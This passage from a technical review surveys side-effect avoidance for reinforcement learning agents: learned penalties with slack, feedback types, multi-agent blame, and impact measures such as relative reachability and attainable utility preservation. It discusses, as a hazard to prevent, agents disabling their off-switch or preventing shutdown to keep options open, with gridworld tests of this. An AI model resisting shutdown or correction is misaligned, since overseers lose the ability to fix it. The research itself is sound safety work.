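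For the original rug, the rewards are −6 and −10, so the slack is 4. For a wall-to-wall rug, the algorithm returns infinity, and the user has to choose a finite value. No harmless policy can give up less reward than the computed slack, because the second solution is the best harmless policy.

The smallest slack that prevents all side effects isn't always sensible. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe an agent that gives up half its expected task reward to avoid side effects completely. If it gave up only a quarter, the remaining penalty would be 3. Many users would accept that penalty, but the algorithm doesn't weigh the lost reward against the penalty. Users can override the slack it chooses, and the researchers suggest showing them solutions for several slack values to compare.

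The algorithm also needs a list of harmful actions, which in practice comes from what the agent has learned. If the agent has wrongly classed a harmless action as harmful, the calculated slack may be too large. It may even be infinite if that action was the only way to complete the task without harm.

### What each kind of feedback tells the agent

Saisubramanian and colleagues compare several ways to collect the data. In the table, $k$ is the fixed penalty the agent records when it learns that an action is unacceptable but not how bad it is. In the experiments, $k$ equals the largest penalty in the problem.

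| Feedback | What the agent receives | What it records | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random queries | The exact penalty for randomly chosen actions in randomly chosen states | That penalty | People can rarely put an exact number on harm |
| Strict approval | A yes or no for random choices, with a no for any harm | 0 or $k$ | Mild and severe harm get the same penalty |
| Lenient approval | A yes or no for random choices, with a no only for severe harm | 0 or $k$ | Mild harm counts as harmless |
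| Corrections | The user watches the agent, stops it when it does something unacceptable and names a better action | 0 for the better action, $k$ for every other action in that state | Other harmless actions count as harmful |
| Demonstrations | Complete examples of the user doing the task | $k$ where the agent would have acted differently, 0 where it would have done the same | Harmless differences count as harmful, and states outside the examples get no data |
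| Exploration | A penalty signal after each action the agent tries | That penalty | Most of the data come from near the original route |

Suppose the robot is about to push the box north onto the rug, and the user stops it and tells it to go east. The robot then records a penalty for going west, even though that would also have kept the rug clean. Demonstrations can cause a similar error. The robot learns penalties from the user's route instead of copying it, and it takes every difference from its own plan as evidence of harm, including differences that come from habit.

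The methods also sample different parts of the environment. Random queries and approval cover it widely, but they require a person to judge isolated actions without seeing what the agent is trying to do. Corrections and demonstrations produce runs of neighbouring states, so each new example adds less information. An exploring agent takes a random action with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, depending on the version tested, and otherwise follows its original policy. In the driving experiment, all three versions gathered data from a narrow region around the original route. These data were often sufficient, because the agent has to pass through that region to do its task well.

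The agent trains a random forest on these examples, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. For box-pushing, the inputs are whether the robot is pushing the box and what type of surface it is on. The model doesn't use coordinates, so what it learns about one rug applies to all rugs of the same type.

### The box-pushing and driving experiments

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the methods in two simulated tasks, each with five layouts on a 15 × 15 grid. In box-pushing, every action takes one unit of time. Pushing the box over one type of surface causes mild harm (a penalty of 5), and pushing it over another causes severe harm (a penalty of 10). In the driving task, each move counts 1 against the agent at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving through a puddle at high speed splashes water, which carries a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby. They averaged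 the results over 100 trials and compared them with those of three other agents. One learned nothing about side effects, one had the correct penalties from the start, and one used an adapted version of Krakovna and colleagues' penalty on deviation from a baseline.

When the agent could avoid all harm, corrections required the fewest examples because each one gave the agent an acceptable action. Random queries and strict approval substantially reduced the harm within 500 queries. Lenient approval did worse because it gave the agent no information about mild harm. Demonstrations were better than no feedback but did not always minimize the harm, even with a larger budget. They provided too few examples of harmful actions, and the user sometimes took a route that the agent's slack did not allow. With all three versions of exploration, the agent learned the penalties in a reasonable number of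 episodes.

The researchers then created box-pushing layouts in which every path to the goal caused some harm. The algorithm could not return a finite slack for these layouts, so they set it to 15 percent of the expected task cost, roughly the upper end of what the avoidable cases had needed. Strict approval now did worse. For example, suppose one route crosses three severe squares with a penalty of 10 each, and another crosses four mild squares with a penalty of 5 each. The true totals are 30 and 20, but an agent trained with strict approval records 10 for every square. It therefore scores the routes at 30 and 40 and takes the more harmful one. Demonstrations, which had done poorly when harm was avoidable, matched the other methods in these layouts. The driving task has no equivalent case because a car can always slow down.

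The researchers varied the slack from 40 to 100 percent of the value the algorithm had calculated, using 7,000 queries for the human feedback methods and 100 episodes for exploration. The harm tended to fall as the slack increased, while performance on the task hardly changed. The agent could therefore avoid harm in these layouts with little loss of performance, and the results provide little evidence about cases where the loss would be large.

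These penalties were also easy to learn. Harm depends on two variables in box-pushing, with about six combinations of values, and on three yes-or-no variables in driving, with eight combinations. The researchers gave the agent exactly those variables as inputs (agents without them learned poorly), and the simulated feedback was immediate and correct. A few hundred examples are plenty for eight combinations, but a home contains far more kinds of harm, and few owners would answer 500 questions about any of them.

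### What users say they would accept

The method depends on users being willing to tolerate some harm, accept slower work and give feedback. *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, 2021) describes a survey that asked about all three. The researchers recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to fill in a preliminary questionnaire. They invited 300 of them to take two further surveys and received 183 valid responses to each.

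One survey was about a Roomba robot vacuum that sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor. The other was about a self-driving car that jolts its passengers by driving fast over potholes or braking hard at stop signs. Participants rated their tolerance as low, medium or high. Their answers varied with the severity of the effect, but in general they would tolerate mild to moderate harm as long as the system minimized it. They were willing to help the system by giving feedback, marking out areas where it could operate safely or rearranging the environment. They were also generally willing to accept slower performance, especially from the car. Saisubramanian's explanation is that human drivers also take longer routes to avoid bumps.

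These answers support the use of slack, at least for minor harm. They give weaker support for learning from feedback, because agreeing in general to help is much easier than supervising a robot for weeks. The scenarios were also imaginary, so participants who said they would tolerate a wet wall might object to one in their own home.

### The first harm

The main objection to learning from feedback is that some of it arrives only after the harm. An exploring robot learns that pushing the box over the rug is bad by doing it. A user may not correct the robot until the dirt is visible. Approval and random queries can avoid this, because a person can judge an action before the agent takes it, but the person has to foresee the harm. An owner who has never thought about the dirt under the box may well approve the route. Saisubramanian and colleagues expect users to learn about side effects by watching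 the agent.

One harmful event can matter a great deal. In the experiments, the agent could not undo any of the side effects. Saisubramanian notes in her talk that mild harm may be enough to make people stop trusting a system and abandon it, even when it does the task better than a human.

Saisubramanian and colleagues reply in part that the method is not meant for safety-critical harm. If one dirty patch is tolerable, the robot can cause it once and learn to avoid a hundred more. For safety-critical harm, they say, avoiding harm might have to rank above the task. This limit is reasonable but hard to apply in advance, because the method is meant for side effects that nobody foresaw, and a designer can't be sure that those will be mild.

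They also propose that an agent explore in a simulator when exploring the real world would be too risky, as with self-driving cars. This prevents the first real harm only if the simulator includes that kind of harm. The designer also has to specify the simulator's penalties, and Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the designer may get them wrong. A simulator works well when designers already know that splashing pedestrians is bad and want the car to learn when it happens. It is much less useful for the rug, because a designer who left the dirt out of the robot's model would probably leave it out of the simulator too. Zhang and colleagues' agent avoids the first harm by leaving every unknown feature alone, but it needs those features in its model from the start.

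### Harm that depends on the whole route

The 2022 method assigns a penalty to each action in each state and sums them. This doesn't work for harm that builds up. Pushing a box over a rug once may leave no trace, while ten passes wear a visible track. A fixed penalty per pass can't total zero for one pass and a large number for ten.

*Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) assigns the penalty to the entire trajectory instead. The agent learns a finite state controller, a machine with a limited number of memory states that changes state as the trajectory unfolds. For the rug, the memory states could count the passes so far. The controller predicts how severe the harm from a trajectory will be, and the agent uses this prediction to plan in a constrained MDP, where it maximizes the task reward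 while keeping the expected harm below a limit. With slack, by contrast, the user limits the loss on the task and the agent reduces harm as far as that allows. A limit on harm suits an owner who can say how much wear is acceptable but doesn't mind how long the delivery takes.

In *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023) also train a model to recognize harmful patterns over time. They combine it with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the safety constraint that the method adjusts as it searches for a policy, so the designer doesn't have to set the weight by hand. They tested the method in discrete and continuous environments and report that it also outperformed the previous best approach to harm from single actions.

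### Harm that several agents cause together

One robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow warehouse corridor may bother nobody, but several doing it at once block the way for human workers. Feedback on one robot's actions would not reveal this, because the harm depends on what the others are doing. Choudhury and colleagues extended the lexicographic approach to such teams and had the agents coordinate their decisions. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, argue that this kind of coordination becomes intractable for large teams.

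In their own method, each robot first plans its task alone. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty for the combined plans and divides it among the robots according to how much each could have done to reduce it. Each robot then plans again with its own share as the second objective. Let $R_N(s)$ be the joint penalty in the current state and $R_N^*$ the largest joint penalty possible. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, robot $i$ gets the blame score

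$$b_i(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(R_N^* + R_N(s) - \min_{s'} R_N(s')\Big).$$

The minimum is over the reachable states $s'$ that differ only in features that robot $i$ controls and that affect the harm, such as the size of the shelf it is carrying. The robot's share of the joint penalty is its score divided by the sum of all the robots' scores.

Suppose two robots cause a joint penalty of 10, which is the maximum. Robot A could reduce it to 4 by carrying a smaller shelf, while robot B cannot reduce it. Their scores are 8 and 5, so A receives a penalty of about 6.2 and B about 3.8. The method penalizes B less, as intended, but B still receives more than a third of a penalty it cannot reduce.

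Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested the method in simulations of underwater sampling, a shared kitchen and a warehouse. It reduced harm more than the alternatives, even when only half the robots changed their plans. They also ran the underwater task with two real wheeled robots on a map where some harm was inevitable. Robots that ignored side effects were in harmful states 40 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for robots using the new method. But the monitor had a model of the harm from the start. The experiments therefore show that dividing a penalty among robots works once someone has specified or learned it, but not how much feedback a team would need to learn it.

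### Choosing which feedback to request

Each kind of feedback misleads the agent in its own way, so an agent might do better by combining several. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) lets the agent choose both where to ask for feedback and in what format. The formats include approval, corrections, demonstrations, ranking two actions by safety, and tracking where the user looks. In some versions, the user also says how severe the harm is.

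To decide where to ask, the agent groups states with similar features, such as all the squares with a vase on a carpet. It asks more questions in the groups where the latest feedback differed most from what it had predicted. It also asks at least one question in every group, so that it doesn't overlook any. To decide how to ask, it picks the format $f$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f \cdot C(f)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f + \epsilon}}.$$

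$\psi(f)$ is the probability that the user will respond in format $f$, and $C(f)$ is the effort it takes them. $V_f$ measures how far the agent's learned model still was from the feedback after the agent last used the format. $n_f$ is the number of times the agent has received the format by round $t$, and the square root gives more weight to formats it has rarely received. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

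Anand and Saisubramanian tested this method in four simulated environments, where it reduced harm as well as or better than the alternatives. Corrections again worked well alone, and they improved the results of weaker formats such as approval and ranking when paired with them. The best order for a pair varied in ways a designer could not easily have predicted, which helps explain why a flexible choice is useful. The agent learned faster from demonstrations followed by corrections when it had to push a box around hazards, but the reverse order was better in a room full of vases. The researchers simulated the feedback in three of the environments and used recorded demonstrations and eye-tracking data from human players in the fourth, the Atari game Freeway. The method assumes that feedback is immediate and accurate and that the agent already has a model of the user's preferences, so its advantage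 may shrink when people answer late or make mistakes.

This agent also has no slack. It adds the task reward and the learned penalty with equal weight, so nothing limits how much task performance it gives up. In a navigation task where some harm was unavoidable, the average cost of reaching the goal rose from 36 for an agent that ignored side effects to 49. An agent given the true penalties averaged 51, so the increase came mainly from the weighting, not from errors in learning. The 15 percent slack used in the 2022 experiments would have capped the cost at about 42.

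## Penalizing change by reachability and attainable utility

A general penalty on change needs no human feedback, whereas a learned penalty depends on feedback, some of which comes only after the damage. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers proposed several general penalties. Most fit the form given earlier, the specified reward minus a weight $\lambda$ times the deviation $d$ from a baseline $b_t$. The designer chooses the baseline, the deviation measure and the weight separately, and a poor choice of any one can make the agent behave badly. Researchers studied most of these problems in gridworlds, small simulated environments where an agent moves from square to square.

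### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works well when the agent is the only source of change, but most environments also change by themselves. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt moves one square after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry customer eats the sushi when it reaches the end. The agent must reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the sushi. Once the customer has eaten, nothing can restore the starting state, so the agent is penalized for something it did not do. It can reduce the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt first, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

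The inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start. It avoids interference because the customer would eat the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing as repeatedly taking a "no-op", an action with the same effect as being switched off. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had defined it as never switching the agent on. Lindner and colleagues point out that the two definitions differ slightly, because an agent can affect its surroundings just by being there.

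The inaction baseline creates a different problem when the task is to prevent something. Suppose a vase is on the belt and will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every remaining step. After collecting the reward, the agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, a behavior called offsetting.

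*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized once, when it takes the vase off the belt. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safely off the belt, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

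A stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which simulates the agent doing nothing after the action and compares the result with a simulation in which it does not take the action either. Turner and colleagues compare the two simulations at one later time, while Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later times. Both approaches need a model of the environment. Lindner and colleagues point out that a rollout misjudges actions that are safe only with a follow-up. If the agent jumps, for example, the simulation has it do nothing afterward, so it never prepares to land.

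Sometimes people want the agent to undo what it has done. In an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent receives a penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so leaving the door open no longer counts as a deviation. The inaction baseline compares the result with a house where the door stayed shut, so the agent has a reason to close it.

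The inaction baseline therefore allows both kinds of undoing, and the stepwise baseline encourages neither. The 2020 paper recommends the inaction baseline and relies on the task reward to prevent the unwanted kind. For instance, the designer could reward the agent for every step the vase is intact, instead of once for taking it off the belt. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other harm. Some tasks have no finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off. They suggest using a causal graph to separate the consequences of the goal, such as the intact vase, from changes made along the way, such as the open door. This would work for tasks with a distinct goal state, but they leave other tasks as an open problem.

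Both inaction baselines also work poorly when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where taking the no-op at any point leads to a crash. The agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it is hard to define without reference to the task. Starting the comparison earlier does not help if the agent takes over from a human driver when the car is already moving.

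Researchers disagree about what the baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues say it should represent a safe policy. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* treats it only as what happens by default, because bad outcomes the agent did not cause are not its side effects. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise treats these baselines as reference points for measuring impact, not for judging performance. The default is a reasonable reference for the sushi, which the customer was going to eat anyway, but a poor one for a driver, whose job is to prevent the default outcome.

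Chance makes the comparison even harder. Suppose a person who walks into the room knocks over a vase 10 percent of the time. The agent should not interfere on those occasions, and it should not break the vase itself on the others. So it needs to know what would have happened on this occasion, not on average. In a simulator, researchers can replay the same random events with the agent doing nothing, but the 2020 paper gives no practical way to do this outside a simulator.

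### Relative reachability

The next choice is how to measure the deviation. Krakovna and colleagues start with the reachability of one state from another. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps it takes to get from $x$ to $y$ under policy $\pi$. If the discount factor $\gamma_r$ is 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, a state two steps away has 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, reachability is just the probability of ever getting there.

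A simple deviation measure is unreachability, $1 - R(s_t; b_t)$, which rises as it gets harder to return to the baseline. But it reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent makes any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase would receive no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more.

Relative reachability looks at every state, not just the baseline:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(b_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\, 0\big).$$

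For each state $s$, the relative reachability penalty measures how much harder $s$ is to reach from the current state than from the baseline state. It counts the difference as zero if $s$ is easier to reach, then averages over all $|S|$ states.

A small example shows the calculation. Suppose a vase can be on a shelf, on the floor or broken. The robot can move it between the shelf and the floor in one step, or break it in one step from either place. Nothing can repair it. With $\gamma_r$ at 0.9, the reachabilities are:

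| State to reach | From the shelf (baseline) | From the floor | From broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Floor | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Broken | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

If the robot puts the vase on the floor, only the shelf state becomes less reachable, by 0.1, so the penalty is 0.1/3, or about 0.03. If it breaks the vase, reachability falls by 1 for the shelf state and 0.9 for the floor state, so the penalty is 1.9/3, or about 0.63. With $\gamma_r$ at 1, moving the vase would carry no penalty, because the robot can move it back.

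The relative reachability penalty also increases with the amount of damage, but not in proportion. Two vases that can each be intact or broken have four possible states. With $\gamma_r$ at 1, breaking one vase puts half of them out of reach and gives a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both gives 0.75. Each further vase adds half as much as the one before, so the tenth adds less than 0.001, and an agent that has already broken nine has very little reason to spare it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, which could reduce this problem, but someone would have to supply the weights.

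The measure compares states one by one because gains can offset losses in a total. Empowerment, an older measure of how much control an agent has over its future, might stay the same if the agent swapped the sushi on the belt for a vase, since the agent would lose some options and gain others. A penalty on lost empowerment could therefore miss the broken vase.

### Attainable utility preservation

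Turner and colleagues point out that a designer who notices a mistake in the reward can correct it, but the correction comes too late if a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment. The agent should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the correct objective, even though nobody has specified it yet. Breaking the equipment would make many objectives harder to achieve, probably including the correct one. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random.

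Let $R_1, \dots, R_n$ be the auxiliary reward functions. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the expected total reward under $R_i$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursues that goal as well as it can. Writing $\varnothing$ for the no-op, the agent receives

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The numerator compares acting with doing nothing at that step, so the stepwise baseline is part of the formula. The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the arbitrary scale of the auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues also allow other ways of scaling the penalty.

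AUP generalizes relative reachability. Suppose the auxiliary set contains one reward function for each state, which gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent reaches that state and nothing otherwise. With the same discount factor, the attainable utility of each goal is then the reachability of its state. Auxiliary goals can also be richer, such as keeping a factory floor clean for as long as possible. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent to handle vases, clean and make widgets, then using what it learned about these goals to limit its impact while it does a more ambitious task. AUP also needs only one Q-function per goal, whereas exact relative reachability compares every pair of states.

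The two measures also treat improvements differently. AUP takes the absolute value of each difference, so gains count as well as losses. In the vase example, putting the vase on the floor makes the floor state easier to reach by 0.1. Counting gains raises the average deviation, before AUP's scaling, from 0.03 to 0.07 for putting the vase on the floor and from 0.63 to 0.67 for breaking it.

Turner and colleagues penalize an agent for gaining abilities as well as losing them, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from preventing its own shutdown. Suppose someone is about to switch the agent off to correct it. An agent that is off cannot pursue any goal, so preventing the shutdown increases its attainable utility for almost every goal. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can also stop the agent from making changes that people want.

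Even with the absolute value, comparing single actions can underestimate the effect of preventing a shutdown. Suppose the agent can disable its off-switch now or one step later. Its attainable utility is almost the same whether it disables the switch now or does nothing, because after doing nothing it can still disable the switch at the next step. Turner and colleagues show that the penalty is 1 for a goal that gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent is on. Comparing with a rollout in which the agent keeps doing nothing and is shut down would make the penalty $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 with the discount factor of 0.996 used in their experiments.

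### Rewarding the agent for future tasks

The 2020 paper takes a different starting point, namely that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterward. An agent that breaks a vase cannot later put flowers in it. The method adds a reward for being able to complete an unknown next task in the same environment:

$$\beta\, D(s) \sum_{g \in S} F(g)\; \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_g(s)}\big].$$

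Each future task is to reach some goal state $g$. $F(g)$ is the probability of that task, and the researchers make all goals equally likely. $N_g(s)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to reach $g$ from its current state $s$. The weight $\beta$ sets how much future tasks matter compared with the current one. $D$ is 1 in the final state and $1-\gamma$ before that, as though each step had probability $1-\gamma$ of being the last.

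On its own, this reward encourages interference. Consider a simplified restaurant with two states, sushi on the belt and sushi eaten, where the agent can keep the sushi on the belt. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and both future tasks are equally likely, the agent receives 0.1β × (0.5 + 0.45) = 0.095β per step while the sushi remains, because it can complete one task at once and the other in one step. After the customer has eaten, it can complete only one of the tasks and receives 0.05β per step. The agent therefore has a reason to interfere unless the task that needs the sushi eaten is at least ten times as likely as the other.

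To prevent this, the method adds an imaginary reference agent that starts the future task from the baseline state. The real agent receives the future-task reward only when both have reached the goal, so the value of each task becomes $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\max(N_g(s),\,N_g(s'))}]$, where $s'$ is the baseline state. If the customer would have eaten the sushi by default, the reference agent cannot get it back, so the real agent earns nothing for saving it. The researchers prove that in a deterministic environment, no policy earns more of this auxiliary reward than the baseline policy does.

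In deterministic environments, this method creates the same incentives as relative reachability. In the three-state vase example, the average value of a future task is about 0.93 if the robot leaves the vase on the shelf, 0.9 if it puts the vase on the floor and 0.3 if it breaks the vase. Putting the vase on the floor therefore loses about 0.03 and breaking it loses about 0.63, the same as the penalties calculated earlier. The future-task version adds a justification for the measure and a formal definition of interference.

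### Choosing the penalty weight

If $\lambda$ is too small, the agent causes side effects, and if it is too large, the agent does nothing. The useful range can be narrow because most tasks require some change. Suppose the box-pushing robot earns 20 points for a delivery and loses one point per step, so it gets 14 points by crossing the rug and 10 by going around. Moving the box and opening doors also count as change, so assume a total deviation of 3 for the route over the rug and 2 for the detour. The robot then crosses the rug if $\lambda$ is below 4, takes the detour if $\lambda$ is between 4 and 5, and stays where it is if $\lambda$ is above 5.

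If the unavoidable changes add one more unit to both routes, no value of $\lambda$ works. The robot crosses the rug when $\lambda$ is below 3.5 and does nothing when $\lambda$ is above 3.5. This happens because the penalty for the delivery itself has become too large, even though the rug matters as much as before.

Designers often start with a high $\lambda$ and reduce it until the agent does its task. Lindner and colleagues warn that this procedure can skip the useful range. They credit Armstrong and Levinstein with the point that this range can be very small. In the original example, a designer who starts at 12 and goes down in steps of 3 sees the robot do nothing at 12, 9 and 6, then cross the rug at 3.

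Turner and colleagues were more optimistic about this procedure, partly because their scaling fixes the upper limit. In most of their gridworlds, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode. The agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal after that, so the penalty's numerator equals its denominator and the agent receives $1 - \lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above 1, this reward is negative and the agent never finishes. But the lower limit can't be found by scaling the penalty, because it depends on how much the agent gains from side effects the designer hasn't thought of.

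The weight may also have to convert between units, such as delivery minutes and lost options. Saisubramanian and colleagues avoid a similar conversion by keeping the task and the penalty separate and letting the user set a slack. Lindner and colleagues suggest that designers could think of $\lambda$ in terms of constraints, because a given weight can correspond to a limit on impact. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's penalty to the oversight of AI agents. Its method raises $\lambda$ during use after undesirable outcomes and lowers it after acceptable ones.

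### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and deviation measures with an agent that learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes. They used the sushi and vase environments and a third in which a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take the shortest route by pushing the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, or a slightly longer route by pushing it to the side. The table gives the results for relative reachability.

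| Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase off the belt | Keeps the box out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction from the start | Yes | Only without discounting, counting losses only | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Attainable utility gave nearly the same pattern. The unreachability penalty failed in the box environment with every baseline. After pushing the box to the side, the agent can push it back, but it ends up on the other side of the box. Both routes therefore make the starting state unreachable and receive the maximum penalty.

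An agent with no penalty already did well with the sushi and the vase, scoring 0.8 and 0.98 out of 1, so these two environments mainly test whether a penalty causes new problems. Only the box tests whether it prevents a side effect. The researchers chose the weight for each penalty by how well the agent then scored on the designer's true preferences, which a real designer could not do. The results show how well each penalty can work with the right weight, but not how easily someone could find that weight.

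Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds with 30 random auxiliary goals. To pass, the agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. They compared the full method with versions that each changed one design choice.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
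|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability (inaction baseline) | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a model of the environment | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP with the starting state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP with the inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
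| AUP counting losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The full method had a perfect model and planned nine steps ahead. The version without a model failed the off-switch test because it could not use rollouts. Turner and colleagues attribute AUP's advantage to its baseline and its use of absolute differences, and they expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used both. The earlier results partly support this expectation. Relative reachability passed the vase test with the stepwise baseline. In a separate off-switch test with the inaction baseline, the agent left the switch alone when the penalty counted gains as well as losses.

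More surprisingly, five random auxiliary goals were enough to protect the crate. If success at different goals were unrelated, the designer would have to generate an enormous number of goals before finding one that did so. The result suggests that an action that greatly affects success at one goal tends to affect success at many others, at least in environments with a few dozen states.

The 2020 experiments tested the future-task reward in sushi, vase and box environments and in puzzles where boxes stood between the agent and some coins. They compared it with a reversibility reward, which the agent receives for being able to return to the starting state. The reversibility reward had no effect once a task required an irreversible action, such as collecting a coin, and the agent then got the boxes stuck just as often as an agent without that reward. The exact future-task method with a baseline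 caused no interference and no side effects wherever it could run, but it ran out of memory on the puzzle with three boxes.

An approximate version with a neural network could handle that puzzle, averaging 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the auxiliary reward. In the restaurant, it interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. The researchers chose the largest weight on the auxiliary reward that still let the agent earn full reward on its task, or at least 90 percent for the approximate version. A designer can choose the weight this way without knowing about the side effects, so the test is fairer than one that tunes the weight on true preferences.

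### AUP in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test environment and noted that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before they could work in large, changing environments. SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent moves around and can create or destroy neighbouring cells. A small disturbance can spread, and the game has billions of possible states.

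*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned rewards for creating gray cells in marked areas in three "append" tasks and for removing red cells in the "prune" task. The grid also contained green cells, which did not affect the rewards. The side effect score compared the green cells at the end of each episode with how they would have developed without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically added about 4 to this score.

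Giving every state its own random reward was impractical at this scale, so the researchers used a single auxiliary reward. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and the images it collected were used to train an encoder, a network that compressed each image into one number. That number served as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward. It spent the remaining 3.9 million learning the task with the AUP penalty, while $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The append-still task got an extra million steps, and the append-spawn agents practised on an easier task first.

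The researchers compared AUP with four other agents. Two learned the task without a penalty, using the standard algorithms PPO and DQN. A third received a simple penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. The fourth used AUP with a random projection of the image in place of the encoder. The table compares AUP with PPO and with the simple penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects (PPO = 100%) | AUP's reward compared with PPO | Simple penalty compared with AUP |
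|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 28% | Higher | Similar side effects, less reward |
| prune-still-easy | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| append-still (more green cells) | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| append-spawn (cells appear at random) | 39% | 111% | Usually earned no reward |

The simple penalty did well on side effects in the three tasks where little changed by itself, because any change from the starting state was a good sign that the agent had disturbed something. AUP's advantage there was that it earned more reward, partly because it barely penalized the agent for moving a crate it could move back. In append-spawn, where new cells kept appearing, the agent with the simple penalty wandered erratically. This is the best evidence in the experiment for preferring AUP to a plain count of changes.

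The version with a random projection was inconsistent. In append-spawn, it earned about as much reward as AUP and caused 48 percent fewer side effects than PPO, but it made little difference to side effects elsewhere. Using one auxiliary reward worked well, but using four or eight worked poorly, even though more goals had meant fewer side effects in the earlier gridworlds. The researchers could not fully explain this. They also suspected that the penalty helped the agent learn its task, which would explain how AUP sometimes earned more reward than PPO. The experiment shows that the penalty reduced side effects, but it gives weaker support to the theory that the penalty works by preserving the agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

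The researchers tested each agent in the same environments it had trained in, usually eight per run. In a separate test with more environments, AUP tended to cause more side effects, but still fewer than PPO in every setting. AUP's behavior also remained sensitive to the weight $\lambda$. With a final $\lambda$ of 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and with higher values, it stopped moving.

### Later versions and uses

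Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a version of AUP in an agent designed to accept correction and shutdown. The agent has five objectives in order of priority: deferring to a human, keeping its off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. Because it cannot observe the world completely, its impact penalty compares beliefs:

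$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big|\bar{u}_i(b) - \bar{u}_i(b')\big|.$$

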